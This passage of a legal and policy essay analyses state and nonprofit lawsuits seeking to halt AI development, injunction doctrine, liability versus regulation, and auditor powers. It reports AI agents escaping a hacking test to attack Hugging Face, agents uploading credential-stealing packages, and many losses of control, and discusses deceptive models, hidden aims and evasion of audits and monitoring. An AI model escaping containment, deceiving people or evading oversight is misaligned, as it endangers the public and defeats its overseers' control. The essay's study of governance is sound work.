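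Public enforcers may find it easier to get an injunction. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to stop a waste company from breaking land-use rules. The California Supreme Court held that when a government body sues under a law that expressly provides for injunctions, and shows that it will probably win, the judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, the judge then compares the actual harms to both sides.

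California's unfair-competition law expressly provides for injunctions, so Bonta could invoke this presumption. If he asked for an order that OpenAI test hacking agents only on machines with no internet connection, OpenAI would struggle to show grave harm, and the presumption would probably be enough for him to get the order. If he instead asked for an end to all training, OpenAI could easily show grave harm, and the judge would have to weigh that harm against the danger to the public.

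A California appeal court applied the presumption against large technology companies in *People v. Uber* (2020). It upheld a preliminary injunction that would have required Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their drivers as independent contractors, despite the companies' warnings about the harm to their businesses. But the legislature had recently written a test for who counts as an employee, and the presumption makes most sense when lawmakers have already decided that the conduct is harmful. No legislature has decided that a particular way of testing AI agents is "unfair", so OpenAI can argue that Bonta is asking the court to presume what he has to prove.

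Florida's ordinary test requires the plaintiff to show a substantial likelihood of winning, irreparable harm without the order, the lack of another adequate remedy, such as damages, and a benefit to the public interest. Uthmeier argues that he has to show only the first, because he is using the state's police power (its general power to protect public health and safety) under a statute that authorises injunctions. A Florida appeal court took a similar view of a local government's case in *Ware v. Polk County* (2005).

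Even if the Highlands County judge agrees, Uthmeier's chances will vary by request. A finding that OpenAI's advertising is deceptive would directly support an order to stop the misleading advertising. It wouldn't be enough to justify an order to stop building models, because OpenAI could correct every advertisement and continue training. For that order, Uthmeier needs to show that the development itself is probably an unfair practice or a nuisance. His evidence of escaped agents supports this much more than his evidence about lonely teenagers does.

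OpenAI can also argue that its pause makes an injunction unnecessary. An injunction prevents future harm, so a judge may refuse one if the conduct has ended and is unlikely to start again. But OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its safeguards, which leaves the timing and the standard to the company. Uthmeier can answer that the order he seeks would change only who decides when training is safe enough to resume.

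The nonprofits face an expense that the states can avoid. A private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction in California must normally post a bond, a guarantee to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to have been wrong. California exempts its own government, and Florida lets a judge waive the bond for the state. If a freeze cost Anthropic, one of the five defendants, 1% of its $65 billion annual revenue rate, a bond covering a year of its losses would be about $650 million.

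### Who may sue, and when a judge may decline the case

Standing is the right to bring a particular case. An attorney general has standing by virtue of the office, but a private plaintiff must have a stake of its own. Under California's unfair-competition law, the plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, so even a well-founded fear that AI will cause a catastrophe is not enough.

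The nonprofits' best support for standing is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association objected to an insurer's policy on referrals to doctors outside its network, and its staff spent about 200 to 250 hours responding. The California Supreme Court held that an organisation has standing if it spends resources, apart from the cost of the lawsuit, responding to an unfair practice that threatens its existing mission.

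A group that protects children online could satisfy this test if it had moved staff from other projects to help families deal with a chatbot's effects. A group that exists to campaign about AI risk may find it harder, because the companies will argue that it would have done the same work anyway. Each plaintiff must also link its costs to each defendant's conduct. The plaintiffs have good reason to prefer a state court, because the US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot create standing in federal court by spending money to oppose a policy.

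Presenting public nuisance as a form of unfair competition may also help the nonprofits because California's Civil Code lets a private party sue over a public nuisance only if the nuisance injures that party in a special way. That is hard to show when the threat is to all of humanity.

A plaintiff with standing can still lose before the judge considers the evidence. Under the doctrine of *equitable abstention*, California courts may decline to order a remedy for unfair competition when doing so would require them to settle complex economic policy, take over an agency's work or monitor an order that would be too burdensome to supervise. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), nursing home residents sought an order enforcing a statutory minimum of 3.2 nursing hours per patient per day. An appeal court agreed that the judge could decline, because deciding which work counted as nursing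 across many facilities was a job for the state health department.

The nonprofits' case looks more suitable for abstention than *Alvarado* did. A judge in *Alvarado* at least had a number to apply. A judge who froze development at five companies would have to weigh possible catastrophe against lost medical research, jobs and investment, with no statute setting the balance. Bonta's case is safer from abstention if he keeps his requests narrow, because courts regularly decide whether a company's statements were misleading or whether it took reasonable care of something dangerous.

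The plaintiffs have a good reply. In *Klein v. Chevron* (2012), a case about petrol that expands in warm weather, a California appeal court refused to abstain and stressed that abstention is generally for disputes that some other body can resolve. The health department could enforce nursing hours, but no California agency has general power over frontier safety. If the courts abstain, there may be no other body in the state to hear the complaint.

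OpenAI might also argue that the legislature already dealt with frontier safety in SB 53 and chose transparency over bans. This argument looks weak. California courts will not use the unfair-competition law to forbid what the legislature has expressly permitted, but SB 53 doesn't expressly permit unsafe testing, and it leaves other laws in force.

### Free speech, interstate commerce and federal law

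The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech from government control, is already at issue in the private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow has argued that the amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), another case over a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

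Calling a product a nuisance does not remove this protection. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court struck down an injunction that had closed a newspaper under a state nuisance law. The closest modern software case is more favorable to the plaintiffs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

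Florida's requests differ in how vulnerable they are to a First Amendment challenge. The request that ChatGPT stop using first-person language is the most vulnerable because it would restrict words. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising. A restriction on training models would mainly restrict conduct, and a judge could defend it as a response to hacking. That defence would be weaker if the judge justified the order by the harmful things a new model might say.

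Under the Constitution, states may not excessively burden trade between states. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so a Florida judge would be regulating engineers who work in California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. But California had regulated sales within its borders, whereas Uthmeier wants to regulate production itself. He could reduce the problem by asking for a ban on selling unapproved models in Florida. This defence is weaker against Bonta because much of the conduct he complains of happened in his own state.

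*Preemption* is the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. OpenAI has already lost an argument based on *complete preemption*, a rare doctrine under which federal law replaces a whole category of state claims, so that a federal court must hear them. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court in September, holding that "complete preemption does not apply". The ruling settled which court would hear the case, but OpenAI can still argue in state court that a federal law defeats particular claims.

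OpenAI would first have to identify a federal law that conflicts with Florida's claim. Congress had not passed a general statute on frontier models by the time Florida filed its motion. OpenAI could cite the Commerce Department's control over releases, but federal permission does not automatically defeat a state claim. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though federal regulators had approved it. A conflict would be clearer if a federal order required OpenAI to build a model that a state judge had forbidden.

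*OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also argued in the private Florida suits that ChatGPT is not a product. A state judge who agreed could dismiss Uthmeier's product-liability claims, but his consumer-protection and nuisance claims would survive.

### What would "third-party approved" have to specify?

A company that disobeys an injunction can be fined, and its officers can be jailed, so the order must tell them clearly what to do. Florida's rules of civil procedure require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail "without reference to a pleading or another document". A Florida judge who wanted OpenAI to follow its own safety framework or a published technical standard would therefore have to write the relevant terms into the order itself.

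Uthmeier's central request has at least three possible meanings. He wants no development without "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to the motion quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), and under that wording an outsider approves the safeguards. But WLRN and WPTV say he wants third-party guardrails *and* approval, which could mean either that an outsider must supply the safeguards or that an outsider must approve each new model.

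"Developing" is also unclear. If "developing new AI models" means training them, the order might not have covered the July hacking test that Uthmeier relies on, because OpenAI had already trained the models in that test. If "developing" covers everything a laboratory does to a model, OpenAI would need approval to fix a security flaw.

The table shows what a judge would have to settle. The definite versions are illustrations, and no party has proposed them.

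| Open question | How OpenAI could exploit a vague answer | A definite version |
|---|---|---|
| Which work needs approval? | Describe new training as an update to an old model | Any training run expected to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and any hacking test of the resulting model |
| Who is the third party? | Pick a friendly consultant | An organisation named in the order, with no other income from OpenAI |
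| What must it examine? | Show it a summary | Listed records, plus direct access to the test environment |
| What must it find? | Argue that the safeguards are "adequate" | No route from the test environment to the internet, and an alarm that reaches staff within an hour |
| What counts as approval? | Treat silence as consent | A signed certificate for each run |
| How long does the order last? | Argue that it lapsed with the model it was about | Until judgment, unless the judge changes it |

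An order with all these details would be enforceable. If OpenAI started a large run without a certificate, Uthmeier could prove it from the company's records, and the judge could punish the company. But like any detailed rule, the order would not cover dangers it doesn't list. For example, an agent could escape by bribing an employee even if OpenAI followed the terms on internet routes and alarms.

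A judge might try to avoid writing the list by requiring only that OpenAI obtain the named organisation's certificate. OpenAI would always know whether it had the certificate, so the order would be clear about what was forbidden. But it would be much less clear about how to get the certificate, and the organisation could refuse to grant it for almost any reason.

In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), a judge had ordered a dockworkers' union to comply with an arbitrator's award and then held the union in contempt. The US Supreme Court reversed because the award stated an abstract conclusion and the order did not tell the union what it had to do. An order to obey whatever conditions an AI auditor later sets could fail for the same reason. An order to obtain the auditor's signed certificate before a defined training run would be more likely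 to be upheld, but it would leave most of the decision about what counts as safe to the auditor.

The other plaintiffs have the same problem and no third party to solve it. The eight states want proof that self-improving models are "aligned with human values", but they would have to specify which values, what test would show alignment, and whether a model that writes code for its successor is improving itself. The nonprofits' request to stop all further development of advanced models needs no safety standard, because there would be nothing to approve. A judge would only have to define an "advanced" model and "development". An order for a complete freeze is therefore easier to write and enforce than one for a conditional freeze, but much harder to justify.

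## Are courts fit to judge whether an AI developer is safe enough?

The pending suits may require judges to decide whether an AI developer's precautions are good enough, although few judges have trained or tested a model. How well they can decide this depends on what the plaintiff asks for. Courts have long experience deciding whether a company kept its promises or carelessly injured someone, but much less deciding whether a company may keep developing a technology that has not yet caused the feared harm.

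### What courts can do that other enforcers cannot

A judge does not need an AI developer's money or cooperation, whereas an auditor may want the developer to hire it again, and an agency's staff may hope to work in the industry later. Judges still face some pressures. Trial judges in California and Florida stand for election, and campaigns cost money. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a state judge should have stepped aside from a coal company's case because the company's chief executive had spent $3 million helping to elect him.

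Courts can also force a company to reveal what it knows. During *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit when the parties exchange evidence, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. In a suit over the Hugging Face attack, the plaintiff could ask about the irregular activity in May that METR and Redwood's review left out, and a judge could order OpenAI to answer. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) recommends giving California's Office of Emergency Services a similar power to compel records and testimony about AI incidents.

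Discovery could reveal incidents that no regulator has heard about. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI. But discovery happens only if someone sues, and a judge may keep trade secrets confidential, so the public can learn less than the court does.

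Judges must normally explain their decisions. Lon Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, defined adjudication as a process in which people take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. He thought a decision reached this way must itself be rational, whereas voters need not justify their votes. If a judge barred Anthropic from selling a model, Anthropic could challenge the judge's reasons on appeal. Juries are an exception because they usually don't explain their verdicts.

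Courts can act when a legislature or president will not, and can rule against the government. After the Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, Judge Rita Lin in California concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism. But judges may also choose to defer to officials. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld an exclusion under another statute, and LawAI notes that the majority deferred to the department's judgments about national security.

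### Weil's case for liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would give courts the main role in AI governance without asking them to approve models. An AI developer profits from a risky system while strangers bear much of the risk, which economists call a negative externality. The usual remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that a tax works well for climate change because economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, but nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular ton. He thinks the reverse is true of AI, because the risk of a training run is hard to price in advance, but people can often trace an actual harm to a particular system.

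Under current law, an injured person would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer did not take reasonable care. Courts examine this narrowly, as Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. In an AI case, it would probably ask whether the developer ran the standard tests, not whether anyone should have released such a poorly understood system.

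Weil would therefore apply *strict liability*, the rule for dynamite and pet tigers. A tiger's owner must pay if it bites someone, however careful the owner was. Under this rule, courts would avoid much of the technical question because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in AI development. The rule also partly answers Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whose view Weil (2025) describes in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) because norms for AI are still forming. Strict liability depends much less on such norms than negligence does.

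Legislators can also adopt a liability rule without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because each developer acts on its own estimate of the risk. A developer that thinks its model is safe should expect to pay little and can release it, while one that thinks its model is dangerous has a financial reason to wait.

Another argument for liability is that it is harder for the industry to turn to its own advantage. A company can lobby the same agency for years, but it cannot know which judges and juries will hear its future cases. However, it can lobby the legislature that writes the liability rules. In 2005, Congress protected gun manufacturers and dealers from liability for crimes committed with their products, and AI companies could seek a similar law. They can also settle the cases they expect to lose, leaving judges to rule mostly on those they expect to win.

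The hardest problem for Weil is a catastrophe too large for the developer ever to pay for, so he proposes making developers pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each another $20 million in *punitive damages* (damages beyond compensation).

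US law makes such an award difficult. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness and that courts resist high multiples of the ordinary damages, and his example uses a multiple of 200. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the ordinary damages or more would be constitutional. Weil has some support from *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld an award of 526 times the ordinary damages, partly because the potential harm was much greater than the actual harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. A legislature could remove the malice requirement but not these constitutional limits.

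The calculation also depends on a system this dangerous always causing a smaller harm first, and on the victims winning. If both happen only one time in ten, the developer would pay an average of $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. To restore the incentive, the jury would have to award $20 billion, which the developer might be unable to pay.

Weil therefore says that near misses must be much more common than catastrophes for punitive damages to work. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion. A system that hid its aims until it could do great damage would cause few near misses.

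The evidence so far partly supports Weil. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to California's attorney general, which suggests that warnings are not rare. But no one can claim damages for an incident that injured nobody. If warning shots proved unlikely, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

Liability also deters only developers that believe they may have to pay. Weil would deal with overconfident developers by requiring them to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A cautious insurer could then refuse to cover a system, which would prevent the developer from deploying it without enough capital of its own. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance will probably not work without liability.

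Weil says that to decide how much insurance to require, regulators must estimate the greatest harm each system is likely to cause. This estimate is open to the same disagreement about AI risk. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how a system failed.

Weil's proposal does little to support the injunctions that states and nonprofits are now seeking, because he wants courts to award damages after harm.

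### Fuller's objection and an order to halt one developer

Fuller argued that courts handle two-party disputes well but struggle with what he called *polycentric* problems, in which each decision changes the right decision on many other points. One of his examples was a bequest of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". A museum that received the Renoir might want the Cézanne less and another painting more, so neither museum could sensibly argue about one painting at a time. He compared such problems to a spider web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others.

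An order to halt one AI developer would affect its customers, staff and rivals, none of whom would be parties to the case. If a Florida judge told OpenAI to stop developing models for a year, some of its customers and engineers would move to Anthropic or Google. Those companies might use the time to test more carefully, or they might hurry to win the customers. OpenAI's safety researchers might have no new models to study.

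Inviting everyone affected to court would not solve the problem. A six-month halt would affect different people from a one-year halt, and an exception for safety research would change the effects again. The judge would have to choose an order before knowing who should be heard about it. Fuller considered this a more basic difficulty than the number of people affected.

The order could fail to reduce the danger. Suppose OpenAI's halted project had a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. If two rivals hurried and this raised each one's chance of an accident by half a percentage point, the total danger would be about the same as before. If three rivals did so, it would be greater. The judge would need evidence about the rivals' plans, which Florida and OpenAI might both lack.

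In Fuller's own example of a safety case, a court holds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a crossing where someone was hurt. The crossing may be no different from any other on the line, and building underpasses at all of them might kill more people than it saved, for example through blasting accidents. The suit concerns only one crossing, so the court may never learn this. Similarly, a ruling that made OpenAI pay heavily for a hacking test that went wrong could lead every developer to test less and miss dangerous abilities.

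Fuller accepted that almost every lawsuit has some polycentric elements and that the question is when they become too important. An order to run hacking tests only on machines with no internet connection would affect OpenAI's costs somewhat and have little effect on its rivals. A judge could hear evidence on whether the precaution works and decide. An order to stop all development is at the other extreme. The nonprofits' decision to sue five developers makes work less likely to move from one to another, but it also means that the order would affect more outsiders, and developers abroad could carry on.

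Fuller thought strongly polycentric problems were best handled by a manager's direction or by agreement between the parties. An agency can act somewhat like a manager. Its decisions would have the same side effects as a court's, but it could consult everyone affected, set one rule for all developers and revise it. Fuller's objection to using courts is therefore strong where a capable agency exists. Where none does and developers have not agreed on limits, a judge who refuses to act leaves the decision to each developer, which has even less reason than the judge to consider everyone else.

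His objection is much weaker against damages. If a court makes OpenAI pay for a break-in, the judge has to measure the harm, but OpenAI's managers can decide whether to change the test, buy better monitoring or delay a model.

### Shavell's four variables

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1983), compares liability with regulation, which sets requirements in advance, as ways to control accidents. It identifies four variables that determine which works better. An injunction against risky development counts as regulation in this comparison, even though a judge issues it, because the judge must decide what is safe before harm occurs.

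| Variable | When it favours liability | When it favours regulation | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more | The authority knows more | Liability, weakly |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The harm exceeds what it can pay | Regulation, strongly |
| Chance of a suit | Victims can identify the cause and sue | The company may escape suit | Regulation |
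| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so few cases arise | Checking compliance is cheap | Liability, weakly |

Developers know more than any official about how they trained and tested their models. Weil relies on this when he argues that agencies are badly placed to write and update detailed rules. But this knowledge does not let developers reliably estimate the chance of catastrophe, and they can fail to act on what they do know. OpenAI, for example, noticed irregular activity two months before the Hugging Face attack. Developers' knowledge therefore gives liability only a small advantage over regulation.

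Developers' limited ability to pay for a catastrophe makes a very strong case for regulation. Weil's $1 trillion catastrophe equals about 15 years of Anthropic's revenue at its July rate. A safeguard that removed a 1% chance of that catastrophe would be worth up to $10 billion to society, but only $1 billion to a company with $100 billion to lose. The company would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion on it.

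Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped plant operators' liability and required them to carry insurance, and the government also regulated the plants directly. Weil rejects this model for AI because, he argues, regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He argues that developers should therefore continue to bear the risk of the largest accidents.

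A developer might also escape a suit altogether. Courts often limit liability to harms that someone could have foreseen, and *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) warns that AI systems may behave in ways nobody could have foreseen. This makes it hard to predict whether a suit will succeed. Other harms have causes too remote for a court. In Weil's example, a company publishes a model that rivals learn from, which prompts another developer to rush out a system that hurts people. The victims could not successfully sue the first company. The Hugging Face attack was easier to trace, since OpenAI's staff connected it to their own agents within days. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system.

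Liability is cheaper to administer than inspection because courts spend nothing on a case until someone brings it, whereas an agency must pay its inspectors every year. But there are only a few frontier developers to inspect, and the cost of inspecting them would be tiny compared with a trillion-dollar loss.

Liability and regulation are each ahead on two variables, but the variables don't deserve equal weight. Liability's better knowledge and lower costs don't give a developer a reason to avoid a loss it will never have to pay for. Under Shavell's framework, requirements that apply before harm occurs are therefore better suited to catastrophic AI risk, while liability is better suited to smaller harms that victims can trace and developers can pay for. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both is generally better than using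 either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape suit or be unable to pay.

### Can judges assess the technical evidence?

A judge in an AI case would have help from expert witnesses. Each side can call them, and the judge decides which of them may testify. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling an expert to show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone can test, or has tested, the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method errs and whether the field accepts it. Florida now follows *Daubert*, and California judges must exclude speculative expert opinion under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012).

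Many judges have struggled with the scientific concepts used to assess expert evidence. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) reports a survey of 400 state court judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers for expert evidence, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4% error rates. They gave more weight to whether a field generally accepts a method.

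The outcome of an AI case could depend on a test's error rate. Suppose a test for deceptive models is right 99% of the time, for both deceptive and honest models, and one model in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 1,000 models, the test would probably catch the deceptive one but also flag about ten honest ones. A model that failed the test would have only about a 9% chance of being deceptive. A judge who took "99% accurate" to mean that the failed model was almost certainly deceptive might halt it because of that mistake.

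The survey is 25 years old, and judges may have improved since. In a survey by CSAFE (2025), a research centre on forensic evidence, the overwhelming majority of judges had received training on such evidence. They still tended to underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than lay people, lawyers and some forensic practitioners did. Judges with more training also reported excluding a larger share of evidence. Training may not have caused the difference, and they may not have excluded the right evidence, but judges do seem able to learn. However, forensic methods have decades of casework behind them, while tests for dangerous AI are new.

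Federal Rule of Evidence 706 and a similar California provision also let a judge appoint an expert who works for neither side. Judges seldom use this power, but it has helped in difficult cases. In 1996 the federal judge overseeing thousands of claims about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the research. They reported in 1998 that the research did not show that implants caused the alleged diseases. A judge in an AI case could similarly ask independent engineers whether a test environment was secure, though a two-year review would be much too slow.

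The judge must not hand the decision itself to an expert. In the 1998 *Microsoft* litigation, a federal appeals court overturned a judge's appointment of a law professor to decide technical and legal questions about the company's software. An appointed expert can explain how an agent escaped, but the judge must still decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

A judge could understand much of the evidence in the AI suits without advanced science, such as whether a test machine was connected to the internet, when an alarm went off and whether staff ignored it. Weil's punitive damages would be far harder to support, because an expert who testified that an AI system had carried a 0.2% chance of catastrophe could not check the figure by deploying the system thousands of times. A judge might exclude that testimony as speculation.

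Weil answers that a regulator would need a similar estimate earlier, with less evidence. This is a good reply about what each can know, but courts and regulators treat uncertainty differently. A plaintiff normally has to prove its case, so a judge who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous should rule for the developer. Under a licensing law that made the developer prove safety, the same uncertainty would keep the model off the market.

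### Lawsuits and the speed of AI development

Major technology cases take years. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026. These releases were 112 days apart on average, and counting any others in that period would shorten the average. The table shows how many 112-day intervals passed before the main trial ruling in four well-known cases.

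| Case | Filed | Main trial ruling | Time | 112-day intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Epic Games v. Apple* | August 2020 | September 2021 | 13 months | 3.5 |
| *United States v. Microsoft* | May 1998 | April 2000 | 23 months | 6 |
| *United States v. Google* (search) | October 2020 | August 2024 | 46 months | 12 |
| *FTC v. Meta* | December 2020 | November 2025 | 59 months | 16 |

These antitrust cases concerned whole markets, so a case about one broken safety promise could move faster. But the table also leaves out appeals and some of the time spent on remedies. In the *Google* case, the judge took another 13 months to decide what the company had to change. By then, AI chatbots had become possible competitors to search engines, and he had to take them into account when he chose the remedy.

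Temporary orders can come much sooner. Eleven days after Epic sued Apple, a judge stopped Apple from cutting off the developer tools for Epic's graphics software, but refused to make Apple restore Epic's game *Fortnite* to its store. Florida's request for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, however, was still pending after 45 days. But judges usually decide on preliminary injunctions with less formal procedures and less complete evidence than at trial, as the Supreme Court observed in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981). A plaintiff who wants to halt AI development before the next model appears is therefore asking for a drastic order on less evidence than a trial would provide.

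How quickly courts act matters less for liability, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has reason to take precautions long before any trial. But this works only if developers know roughly what they will owe. Weil concedes that litigation may establish the rules too slowly, so he wants a legislature to set them.

Courts can also reduce the problem by ruling on a developer's practices instead of a particular model. A ban on selling GPT-5.6 Sol might be pointless by the time a trial ended, but an order to keep tests of hacking ability off the internet would still apply to OpenAI's next model.

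## Could an auditor be given the power to stop a model?

Lawmakers can empower an auditor, from weakest to strongest, to report privately to the developer, publish an opinion, issue a certificate that earns the developer legal benefits, grant or withhold approval that the developer needs to proceed, or veto a model with no appeal. Illinois will require a published opinion starting in 2028, and Connecticut has created a pilot in which certificates help companies in court. No American law yet requires a developer to get an auditor's approval to proceed with a frontier model.

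### Private reports and published opinions

In the White House Accord, six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An auditor's report that only the company's managers read would apparently satisfy that wording. Such a report improves safety only if the managers will act on bad news while their rivals carry on. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, even though the people who tested it had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe.

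Publishing an auditor's opinion also lets outsiders react to it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, describes Apollo's terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

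Apollo's terms are an improvement on those of METR and Redwood, which had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards when they reviewed the Hugging Face attack. But thezvi considers Apollo's terms well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Even a frank report will change what OpenAI does only if customers, insurers or an attorney general respond to it.

### Certificates that earn legal benefits

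Some proposals reward developers for passing an audit. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a "private governance" scheme, which he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation. A developer that volunteers for certification by an independent verification organization (IVO) would be protected from some kinds of liability. Connecticut enacted a milder version in spring 2026. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot, and their certificates will help companies in court but won't fully shield them.

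This approach could attract developers that no state could force to accept an audit. It works only if certified developers are safer. If an auditor certifies a dangerous model, the people the model injures lose part of their claim, so they are worse off than if nobody had audited it.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl says he thinks this outcome is likely. He compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad packages of loans before the 2008 crash. The government had certified those agencies too. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to a more lenient competitor, and the penalties came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. The comparison fits a full liability shield better than it fits Connecticut's milder law, under which an injured person can still try to show the court what the auditor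 missed.

### How much an auditor can find out

How much power an auditor should have depends partly on how much it can learn. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor can be in its conclusion, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
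|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Testing found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' inner workings, logs, safety documents and staff | The company ran the tests it claims and followed its release procedure | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
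| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model and authority to examine any decision | The company has no large undisclosed training run | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and several independent teams | The company complied, even if it had tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

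The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the overall danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might approve a public chatbot while the company runs a more dangerous model internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in an internal test.

Most assessments in December 2025 fell well short of these standards. Assessors usually had the same access as ordinary users, made one-time assessments, focused on models more than companies, and depended on the companies' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy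 investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027. Apollo's work at OpenAI looks closer to AAL-2 in its length and access, though it covers only selected questions.

An auditor needs less assurance to stop a model than to approve one. An AAL-1 auditor that gets a model to carry out a novel cyberattack has good evidence for a halt, but one that finds nothing has only a weak basis for approval, because it took most of the company's statements on trust. A gate requires approval, so it needs at least AAL-2, or AAL-3 if the developer might lie.

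Developers could easily afford the audits. A $5 million audit would cost Anthropic about 40 minutes of revenue at its July rate. Time is a bigger problem, because a four-month audit would last longer than the average 112 days between OpenAI's recent releases. Auditors would have to work inside the company all year, or developers would have to release models less often.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies much more power than auditors have now. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Governments, they argue, lack the technical skill to turn laws into detailed requirements for AI. Industry bodies have the skill, but voters have no control over them. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose to divide the work:

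1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
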